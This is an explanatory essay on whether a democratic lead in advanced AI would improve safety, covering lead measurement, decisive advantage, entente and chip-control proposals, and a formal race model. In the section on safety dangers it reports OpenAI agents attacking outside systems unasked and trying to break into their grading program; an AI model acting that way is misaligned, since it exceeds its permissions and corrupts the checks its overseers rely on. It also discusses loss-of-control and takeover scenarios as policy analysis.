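# Whether a decisive lead in advanced AI would let democracies improve safety outcomes

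## The question and the terms it turns on

The debate over a democratic lead in AI is about whether the world would be safer if democracies, above all the United States and its allies, were well ahead of authoritarian states in building the most capable AI systems. Supporters argue that a country far in front has time to develop AI carefully and can press others to accept safety rules. Critics answer that chasing the lead causes the haste that makes AI dangerous, that nobody can make the lead large or lasting, or that it would put too much power in too few hands. People disagree partly because they use "lead" to mean anything from a few months' advantage on software tests to world domination.

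American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that their lead has averaged seven months since 2023. Both governments speak of a competition, and the US AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But Amodei said democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them.

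### What a country can lead in

A lead is how far one side's best AI is ahead of a rival's, and analysts usually give it as the number of months the rival needs to catch up. For example, the Beijing company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found that its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, so the American lead was about six months (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). In cyber tasks, such as exploiting flaws in software, GLM-5.2 was level with an Anthropic model of February 2026, so the lead in that area was about four months.

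Measuring the lead in percentages gives a different impression from measuring it in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Such figures depend heavily on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 on graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9. The scores were close because both models had nearly mastered the material. On a test of building working attacks on browser software, they scored 21.4 and 57.2. Measuring in months is less prone to this distortion, but a month's lead is worth more when AI is improving quickly.

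Besides model capability, a country can lead in compute, the computing power that developers need to train AI models and run them for users. Compute comes from advanced chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, ranks compute above every other ingredient, partly because developers with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods sooner. A country can also lead in use, meaning how widely its businesses, public bodies and armed forces adopt AI.

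A country can be far ahead in one of these and barely ahead in another. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia, yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Anthropic puts this down to talent, loopholes in export controls (the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China) and distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, gives more weight to China's open approach. Most Chinese labs publish their models for anyone to download and adapt. Wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026 developers had built over 100,000 variants of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Williams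 (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

How much a lead in AI capability matters depends on how quickly a state can put it to use. Anthropic expects a state that controls a model with a new military ability to deploy it "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows that pattern, a rival six months behind on models loses little, since neither side can absorb a new model in six months. Ding grants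 that AI could break the pattern if it speeds up its own development, but he expects organisations to adapt slowly even then.

### When a lead would be decisive

Some arguments require much more than a lead of months. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this definition in *Against racing to AGI*. The advantage needed grows as everyone else's technology improves. The EA Forum page *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating rivals may also be much harder than threatening to destroy them, because domination requires being safe from any attack they could mount, now or later.

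Even in hindsight, it is hard to say who has had a decisive advantage. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that the United States had one just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs and could have struck Soviet cities before Moscow could recover. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

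The same readers discussed how much more productive a team would have to become to dominate. By one estimate, a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano remarked that this would still leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Another reader objected that a project need not outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower the armies. A national project would also start from a larger base. With a hundred billion dollars, it would need a hundredfold increase, which is still far more than a six-month lead. American developers have been ahead since 2023, but the United States has not come close to dominating China.

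Those who think a short lead could become decisive usually rely on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly increase AI capability by improving their successors. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The abilities of human researchers currently limit the pace of progress. Once AI does most of the research, each improvement in AI speeds up the next, so whoever reaches that stage first pulls away. Suppose the follower stays six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if the explosion is fast.

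The early stages may have begun. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that developers could be close to automating AI research, but adds that nobody can predict exactly how much this will speed up AI development.

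Whether a decisive threshold exists also affects whether "race" is the right word. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the term for a contest with a clear end state, and think a decisive advantage is the only plausible end state for AI competition. They note that competition for GDP, by contrast, is not a race. Anthropic dislikes the word because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. The company wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be larger than today's but would not amount to world domination.

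### Safety from what

"Safety outcomes" here means how well AI development avoids four dangers that Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The first is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. The second is misuse, in which someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe, for example by making a biological weapon. The third is war between great powers, and the fourth is a lasting seizure of power, in which a regime uses AI to make itself impossible to remove.

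Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend, mostly addresses loss of control. It is difficult because developers train models on examples and rewards rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a model can learn something other than what they wanted. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei fears a swarm that is just as badly aligned and far more capable. Solving alignment would not remove the other dangers, because a perfectly aligned system would carry out a dictator's orders, and two countries with such systems could still go to war.

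A lead can therefore reduce one danger and increase another. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, rate several strategies on each danger. One is a US national project, in which the government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Another is light regulation of private companies, which is close to the present arrangement. They rate the risk of misuse as high under light regulation but low under a national project, because a central project can impose safeguards and limit the spread of dangerous models. They rate the risks of war and lasting seizure of power as middling under light regulation and high under a national project. They rate the risk of loss of control as high under both.

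These judgements come from two analysts who regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly all cognitive tasks. Someone more hopeful about alignment would rate that danger lower in every case. But the argument for treating the dangers separately does not depend on the analysts' pessimism. For instance, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a government has a reason to attack first if it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. That reason remains however well the rival has aligned its systems.

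### Which democracies, and which rival

In Anthropic's paper, "democracies" means the United States and its allies, and the rival is the Chinese Communist Party, as distinct from the Chinese people. Anthropic says it singles out the Party because China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs close to the frontier, and because the Party runs the world's largest authoritarian state and already uses AI for censorship, surveillance in Xinjiang and hacking. Anthropic also competes with Chinese labs, so it has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends. That interest does not refute its reasons, but it does mean they should be checked against outside evidence.

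"Democratic lead" can mean a lead in compute or a lead in model capability. The compute lead belongs to an alliance, and Anthropic credits companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands for it as well as American ones. The lead in model capability belongs to private companies in the United States alone, since every frontier model since 2023 has been American by Epoch AI's index. Voters in Seoul or Amsterdam have no say over how those companies use their lead, and American voters have only an indirect say.

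The two camps also overlap. In ChinAI, Ding cites Perplexity, an American company that lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. One side's lead means less when its companies build on the other side's work.

### Holding a lead and seeking one

The debate involves two questions, and people often answer one as if it settled the other. The first is whether, once a country held a lead, developers would use the time for safety work and rivals would become more willing to agree to rules. The second is what effects the attempt to gain that lead would have.

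Anthropic's main safety argument is about holding a lead. The company argues that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate, so a comfortable lead should relieve the pressure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write mostly about seeking a lead. They define a country as racing when its main reason for decisions about AI development is to reach advanced AI before others. Such a country avoids anything that would slow it down and tries to slow its competitors, which they expect to reduce safety whoever wins.

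Holding a lead could improve safety even if seeking one harms it. A two-year lead might make careful development possible, while the effort to build it provokes China into moving faster and encourages American companies to neglect safety. A country could also gain a lead without racing, if its rival suffers setbacks or its own scientists do better work. The distinction matters for export controls. They may lengthen the lead, which is a point in their favour if holding a lead improves safety, but Ding warns that seeking a lead through tighter controls will undermine cooperation with China on AI safety. Ding is also not convinced that a large American lead produces safer outcomes.

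### What could count as evidence

Much of the disagreement is over predictions about technology that does not yet exist. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect rapid progress and think the first builder of superintelligence will control it and overpower everyone else. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect equally rapid progress but think the builder will lose control. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without changing the balance of power. Depending on who is right, a lead of several months could give its holder power over everyone else, no benefit, or a moderate economic advantage.

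No experiment can settle the question, because there is only one United States and one China, nobody can assign leads at random, and the worst outcomes would be permanent. Researchers have to use less direct evidence. Economists and game theorists model how the size of a lead changes the incentive to take risks, but their results depend on their assumptions. Strategists examine whether any advantage in AI could overcome nuclear weapons or sabotage. Testing bodies measure the present gap, and historians can study what states did with earlier technological leads, none of which involved a technology that might improve itself. Researchers can also study how the leading companies and governments behave and how strong the institutions that would restrain them are. Simulation games and surveys record how people choose, or expect to choose, when the stakes are imaginary. The conduct of these companies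 and governments is the closest thing to a direct test, but it covers a lead of months, and Anthropic's proposal is for one of a year or two.

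## The argument that a democratic lead would make AI safer

People who want democracies to lead in AI usually worry both that American developers could build a system they cannot control and that an authoritarian government could develop advanced AI first. Slowing down would ease the first worry and speeding up would ease the second, but when the two sides are level, easing one makes the other worse. In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that a large enough American lead could resolve this conflict, because American developers could slow down and still finish first.

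Most of the case comes from four texts. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), argues that a long lead would give democracies room to be cautious. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (July 2024) proposes a group of states that would regulate AI at home and control the supply of chips abroad. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) calls on democracies to form a coalition and gain an advantage. The fourth text is Anthropic's May 2026 paper on what the world might look like in 2028.

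Together these texts contain five arguments. A lead could allow more time for safety work, reduce the pressure to release models early, give the leading side bargaining power over a rival, let that side set standards for other countries, or keep the strongest systems away from repressive governments. The arguments rest on different premises, so some could hold even if others fail.

### Time for safety work

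Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion, and he thinks developers may have to slow down in the middle of it. They might wait six months to get more assurance that their systems are safe, or move a large share of their compute from capability research to alignment. A developer with a rival two months behind would not dare to do either. A developer two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), likewise describes a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. Spending the lead means letting the gap narrow on purpose. The argument runs as follows:

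1. Some safety problems take time to solve, and more time makes a solution more likely.
2. A developer that is far enough ahead can slow down without losing first place.
3. Developers that can afford to slow down will do so, and will use the time for safety.
4. Therefore, a lead reduces the risk of losing control of AI.

The third premise is the most open to doubt. A lead allows a developer to slow down, but the company could instead use the time to win customers or get further ahead. The best evidence would be whether developers that already had a lead postponed training or release when tests went badly, and whether they gave their safety teams more compute.

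The first premise could also be false, because some problems may appear only in models more capable than any that exist when the developer pauses. Aschenbrenner partly avoids this difficulty by placing the delay during the intelligence explosion, when the developer would already have very capable systems to study.

How a country gets its lead also matters. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can accelerate or hold its adversary back. A country that accelerates has less time to be careful. He prefers export controls because they widen the gap without bringing dangerous systems closer, although he added that the plan "may be futile".

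### Spending six months of an 18-month lead

If an American developer were 18 months ahead of the best Chinese lab and stopped capability work for six months, its lead would shrink to 12 months, but only under certain conditions. Amodei's example was a two-year lead with six months spent on safety.

The argument also requires the rival to keep to its old pace. Suppose the rival is 18 months behind at that pace when the leader pauses for six months. If the rival doubles its pace, perhaps because its government sees a chance to overtake, it makes 12 months of normal progress during the pause and needs only three more months to reach the point where the leader stopped. If export controls instead cut its pace by a third, it makes four months of normal progress during the pause and needs another 21 months to reach that point. The same pause can therefore use up most of the lead or none of it,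 depending on how fast the rival moves.

The developer also has to keep its model from being copied. During a six-month pause, the finished model sits on the developer's servers while spies try to steal it. Amodei said running a stolen model is fairly easy, though using it to build the next one is much harder. He thought protecting the strongest models from theft by states for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and the models' own skill at cyber defence. Aschenbrenner was more worried, writing that China could steal an automated AI researcher and, by taking fewer precautions, get through the intelligence explosion before the United States. Even without theft, rivals can use distillation to catch up if the developer keeps selling access to its model during the pause.

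Other American companies could also overtake the one that pauses. A company two months behind would take first place two months into the pause. The United States would still lead China, but the safety work would be going into a model that is no longer the most capable. Amodei answers that a law can bind all American companies at once, whereas no law can bind both the United States and China. A national pause would therefore need a lead over China and either legislation or an agreement among the companies.

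Finally, the developer has to know how far ahead it is. Outsiders mostly estimate the gap from models that companies have released. If the rival has a better model that it hasn't released and the true lead is ten months, the six-month pause leaves a lead of four months.

A developer could also use six months of its lead without pausing development. Suppose both sides normally advance at the same pace, and that progress is proportional to compute. If the leader moves a third of its compute to safety for 18 months, it makes 12 months of progress while the rival makes 18. Its lead falls from 18 months to 12, as it would after a six-month pause, but its safety researchers always have the latest model to work on. Under either method, the leader can use each month of its lead only once. Three six-month pauses would use all 18 months, and one would use nearly all of the seven-month lead that Epoch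 AI estimates.

### Less pressure to release early

Anthropic's argument about the pressure of a close race takes this form:

1. Companies shorten their safety testing, and governments avoid regulating, partly because they fear that China will overtake.
2. A larger lead would reduce that fear.
3. Other pressures would not take its place.
4. Therefore, with a larger lead, companies would test more thoroughly and governments would regulate more.

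The third premise is the weak point here too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another for customers, and they would still do so if every Chinese lab were two years behind. Amodei accepts that rivalry at home is a problem and relies on regulation to deal with it. American lawmakers have rejected AI bills on the grounds that China would jump ahead, an objection he called "absolutely correct". In his version, the lead would help indirectly, by removing that objection so that lawmakers would pass rules restraining every company equally.

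Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives a reason to doubt this. He complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation, and he blames the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn. If money is the main obstacle, a longer lead would remove lawmakers' stated objection but not that obstacle. He also reports that California and New York have passed laws requiring large AI developers to be open about their safety practices. Both states did this while the American lead was a matter of months, so light regulation, at least, does not seem to need a long lead.

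Researchers could check the premise by comparing how long American companies test their models when Chinese labs are close behind and when those labs are further back. They could also check whether American companies rush out new models more after Chinese releases or after releases by American competitors. If domestic releases have the larger effect, a lead over China would do little to slow American companies down.

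### Bargaining power and the entente strategy

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", and uses it to reach an international settlement. To gain that lead, the coalition would secure the chip supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. As support for the coalition grew, its adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better to stop competing and accept the benefits than to fight a stronger opponent. Amodei called this his "current guess" at the best approach and attributed roughly the same plan to a forthcoming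 paper from the research organisation RAND.

Aschenbrenner proposes a different bargain, in which the United States would wait until it was clear that it would win, then offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

He favours a lead partly because he doubts that a treaty between equals could work before then. American and Soviet negotiators could agree on cuts in the 1980s because each side still kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that cheated with a crash programme would have gained little. In AI, a secret programme that put one side a few months ahead might be decisive, so each side would fear that the other was cheating.

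Both plans depend on the following reasoning:

1. The rival concludes that it cannot catch up.
2. The leader can offer benefits that the rival wants and cannot get elsewhere.
3. The rival would rather accept the offer than turn to sabotage, war or a hidden programme.
4. Each side can check that the other is keeping its promises.
5. Therefore, a lead can bring a rival to accept safety rules.

Aschenbrenner defends the third premise by saying that the losing side will have no option but to negotiate. Yet he also warns that everyone will have a strong incentive to disable enemy data centres before one country pulls irreversibly ahead. A country that can still attack has an option besides negotiating. He wants the leader to make its offer partly to prevent such an attack, but the offer could come too early, while the rival still hopes to win, or too late, after the rival has decided to strike.

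Whether autocracies would accept a democratic coalition's offer also depends on its terms. Aschenbrenner promises to leave other governments alone, while Amodei hopes democracies could give people in autocracies information and AI services that their governments couldn't block. Anders Corr's *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025) welcomes Amodei's strategy and describes it in two stages. First, the coalition would offer China AI-enhanced goods and services if it stops aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. Then AI would defeat Chinese censorship, and citizens could build a movement for democratic reform. A government that expected this outcome would have good reason to refuse the initial offer.

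Beijing may also want the benefits less than the plan requires. In his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), said that the Chinese Communist Party aims to free China from foreign inputs while making other countries depend on Chinese products. Amodei has suggested letting Chinese users rent time on American models to develop drugs or produce energy more efficiently, while blocking weapons research. But if Chhabra is right, the Party may see renting American models as a dependence to avoid.

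O'Keefe writes that nobody knows whether compliance monitoring can work without placing a greater burden on states and their citizens than they would accept. Some proposals would use features of the chips themselves to show how their owners have used them, but it is unclear how well those features would withstand a determined government's attempts to defeat them.

Anthropic says the prospects for talks with China are best when the United States has a large advantage. Evidence for or against this could come from how states behaved when they were losing earlier arms races, and from whether Chinese officials become more willing to discuss AI safety as the gap widens. Amodei said in early 2025 that, as he understood it, an American delegation had found little Chinese interest in AI safety. He guessed that agreements might make things 10 percent safer, and thought that really convincing evidence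 of danger to civilisation could persuade both governments to do more. Such evidence would give them a reason to cooperate whichever side was ahead.

### Setting standards through chips and markets

A coalition might also spread safety rules by controlling exports that other countries need. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposes that member states make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes; to share its benefits, especially with poorer countries; and to work together, mainly through export controls, to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments.

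An international body would negotiate the safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Expert inspectors and other member states would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to advanced chips and AI software. This threat is credible because the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain when O'Keefe wrote. The Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them.

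The argument is then:

1. Countries that want frontier AI need chips or models from the coalition.
2. The coalition makes access conditional on safety rules.
3. Members enforce the rules at home, including on their own leading companies and governments.
4. Therefore, the rules spread to countries that would not otherwise adopt them.

The coalition has power only if the first premise holds. O'Keefe grants that the plan would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry, unless the coalition then admitted China. He leaves open whether only democracies should be able to join. More broadly, AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* judges it unlikely that either the United States or China will keep a large enough lead to spread its values around the world for long without a challenge. The relevant evidence is which chips and models other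 countries buy.

The second premise conflicts with another of Anthropic's aims. The company wants the United States to promote exports of American AI so that cheaper Chinese products do not become established abroad. But a seller trying to win market share has a reason to drop conditions that put buyers off. Insisting on strict safety terms could therefore make it harder to become the main supplier, particularly in countries where a Chinese company offers a product nearly as good without them. Researchers could check whether American export deals contain any safety requirements.

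Sharing the benefits is also risky because a country could join, receive chips and model files, and then leave with both. O'Keefe wants to design benefits that help members without making this possible. Subsidised access to a model running in another country's data centre would be safer in this respect than free hardware, but it would make the recipient more dependent.

O'Keefe also acknowledges weaknesses in the third premise. His plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may instead regulate their national champions leniently for the sake of security, or build frontier systems themselves. The temptation to do either may be strongest in countries that see AI as a contest they must win.

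### Keeping the strongest systems from repressive governments

The argument about repression is mainly that an autocrat could use AI to seize power and keep it. Autocrats currently rely on many people to watch, arrest and punish others, and some of those people refuse the worst orders. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could remove this limit. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police loyal to one leader, with AI lie detectors to find dissenters. Past dictatorships eventually ended, but one with these tools might never face a coup or a successful uprising. Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants societies to stay able to correct their mistakes.

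As premises:

1. Powerful AI would let a government repress its people without needing their cooperation.
2. Authoritarian governments are more likely than democracies to use it in this way.
3. A democratic lead would keep sufficiently powerful systems out of authoritarian hands.
4. Therefore, a democratic lead reduces the risk of permanent dictatorship.

The difficulty is in the third premise. If Chinese labs are 18 months behind, they get a repressive capability 18 months after American labs do, so the lead delays the danger without removing it. A government also does not need the best model in the world to watch its own citizens, who have no comparable AI to resist with. Amodei acknowledges this when he describes a world divided into rival blocs, none able to conquer the others, in which each regime still uses AI to control its own population.

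A lead in AI does more to prevent conquest from abroad than to protect people living under an autocracy. Defending against another country's drones or cyberattacks requires AI roughly as good as the attacker's, so democracies would be safer if they were level or ahead. To protect people inside an autocracy, however, democracies would have to deny its government powerful AI indefinitely, or change how it behaves before it catches up. Amodei hopes that a coalition with predominance in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, but this would require much more than developing a powerful model first.

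It is unclear how much frontier models make repression more effective, and how much repression depends on cameras, personal data and police. China's surveillance system in Xinjiang used facial recognition and biometric records rather than anything like a modern frontier model. If AI well below the frontier is enough for repression, even a two-year lead would protect few people from it.

### How large a lead each argument needs

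The arguments differ in the kind of lead they require as well as in its length.

| Use of the lead | Main danger it could reduce | What the country must lead in | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for safety work | Loss of control | Models | Moderate: longer than the planned delay, with a reserve |
| Less pressure to release early | Loss of control and misuse | Models | Moderate, but obvious to companies and lawmakers |
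| Bargaining power | War, and loss of control elsewhere | Models, compute and military use | Moderate for limited agreements; close to decisive for a rival to give up competing |
| Setting standards | Misuse and loss of control | Chips, and models that other countries want to buy | A dominant share of supply; a short lead in models could be enough |
| Denying AI to repressive governments | Lasting seizure of power | Models and compute | Moderate for a delay; decisive or permanent for lasting denial |

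The first two arguments fit Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years is not feasible, so his case for safety cannot depend on one. Yet the entente strategy seems to require a larger advantage by the end, when adversaries face a "superior foe" and give up competing. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people who favour racing usually avoid Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". Amodei instead writes of "robust military superiority", which is less than world domination but much more than having a better AI product.

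He has also suggested that an intelligence explosion could enlarge a moderate lead. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes him as writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If that happened, the more ambitious plans would become feasible, but the rival would have more reason to strike before it was too late. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years so that democracies can be careful, but he also thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Because a lead of the same length could serve either purpose, China could not easily tell whether the United States wanted it for safety or for domination.

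A single lead also cannot provide all of these benefits in full, though supporters sometimes list them together as if it could. A developer that spends six months of its lead on safety has six fewer months to bargain with, and a repressive government catches up six months sooner. A country that wanted the most leverage over Beijing would preserve its lead, while one mainly worried about losing control of AI would use as much of it for safety work as it safely could.

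### The two scenarios for 2028

In the first scenario of Anthropic's May 2026 paper, the United States tightens export controls, stops most chip smuggling, and closes the loophole that lets Chinese companies use restricted chips in foreign data centres. It also deters distillation and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. China does not match a major American model released that year until 2029 or 2030.

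According to this argument, a decisive lead in AI would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. American AI would become the basis of the world economy, and Chinese companies would sell to few countries outside a small group of autocracies. Better cyber defences would make democracies harder to attack. Other countries would join the democratic coalition because it was ahead, which would enlarge its market and help it stay ahead. The United States would also gain leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

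In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and win customers with models that are cheap and good enough.

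Both scenarios assume that transformative AI arrives by 2028 and that American policy largely determines how much compute China has. The first also assumes that China cannot make enough advanced chips of its own or find another way around the shortage, and that countries will align with the leader rather than balance against it. The second assumes that a country slightly behind on models can still gain the advantage by adopting AI faster. Chhabra had similarly warned the Senate that the United States could "sprint ahead" on frontier systems and still lose the longer contest over adoption.

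In Anthropic's first scenario, a growing lead gives governments time to write rules, but no developer uses that time to slow down. Using a lead for safety work would normally shrink it. The scenario therefore illustrates bargaining power and standard-setting much better than it illustrates Aschenbrenner's idea that a lead provides a margin for alignment work.

The gap in the second scenario is about the same as today's, so part of Anthropic's argument can be tested before 2028. If a lead of a few months causes companies to neglect testing and governments to avoid regulation, those effects should already be visible.

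Anthropic's two scenarios also omit some possibilities that matter for safety. American companies could be two years ahead of China and still race one another. China could respond to tighter controls by moving faster or threatening Taiwan. Neither scenario describes a developer losing control of its AI, which is the danger that the time for safety work is supposed to reduce. Critics of the strategy focus on such omissions. Max Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* calls the entente approach "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's security interests.

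### The interests of those making the argument

Several of the people and companies making this case could profit from it. Anthropic, for example, could benefit from controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors. Amadori and colleagues cite a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The lead that Anthropic tells policymakers would make AI safer was therefore also part of its pitch to investors. According to The Decoder, critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, and others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. After publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner founded an AI-focused investment fund, which managed over $1.5 billion according to an Aalborg University course page. O'Keefe disclosed that he had worked at OpenAI.

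Amodei replies that companies in a healthy democracy should be able to argue for good policy for its own sake. He adds that Anthropic has supported regulation and export controls even when they conflicted with government policy, and despite warnings that this could bring unfavourable treatment. He also lists AI companies themselves among the groups that could misuse AI to gain power, and says their governance deserves close scrutiny. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and Chhabra said it was the only frontier company to have done so. Turning away these customers costs Anthropic money, but it also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to copy its models.

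Amodei's reply is good for much of the argument. Outsiders can measure how many chips China makes, how far behind its models are and whether smuggling is falling, and the answers do not depend on who profits from the controls. But the case for buying time also depends on what the leading companies will do with it. Policymakers would be relying on a promise from the companies that benefit from the controls, unless a law required those companies to use part of their lead to improve safety.

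## What formal race models say about the size of a lead

Whether a longer lead would make developers more careful depends partly on their incentives, which economists and game theorists have studied with mathematical models. These models include the size of the lead, unlike the prisoner's dilemma tables that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss, which only rank the possible outcomes. A longer lead makes AI safer in some of the models and more dangerous in others, depending on what the leader wants and what the follower can do.

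### How much safety a lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

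In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

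Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The follower then reasons as follows:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D.
2. If it overtakes, its AI works with a probability of just under s − D, so that is what overtaking is worth.
3. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of seeing the leader succeed.
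4. It therefore prefers to overtake if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to D/e before the follower prefers to cut corners and overtake. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. It implies these chances of disaster:

| Lead (D) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
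|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 1, the leader can adopt a safety level of only 0.25, which leaves a 75 percent chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces this to 50 percent.

The model expresses a lead as a fraction of the delay that full precautions would cause. If full precautions would delay a project by two years, a six-month lead is 0.25, and the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants is 0.5 to 1. If the delay would be ten years, even a 24-month lead is only 0.2. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so nobody can say where the present lead falls on this scale.

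The model also assumes that a leader would use its lead for safety, which is one of the main points in doubt. Winning is worth 1 however far ahead the winner finishes, so a leader's only use for spare time is to take more precautions.

### More rivals and more information

The lead that matters in this model is the gap between the top two teams, which tends to shrink as more teams join. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the average gap between two teams is a third and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. With five teams, the gap is a sixth and the chance of disaster is 83 percent. Extra teams can reduce the risk only when each team knows its own capability but not the others', and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

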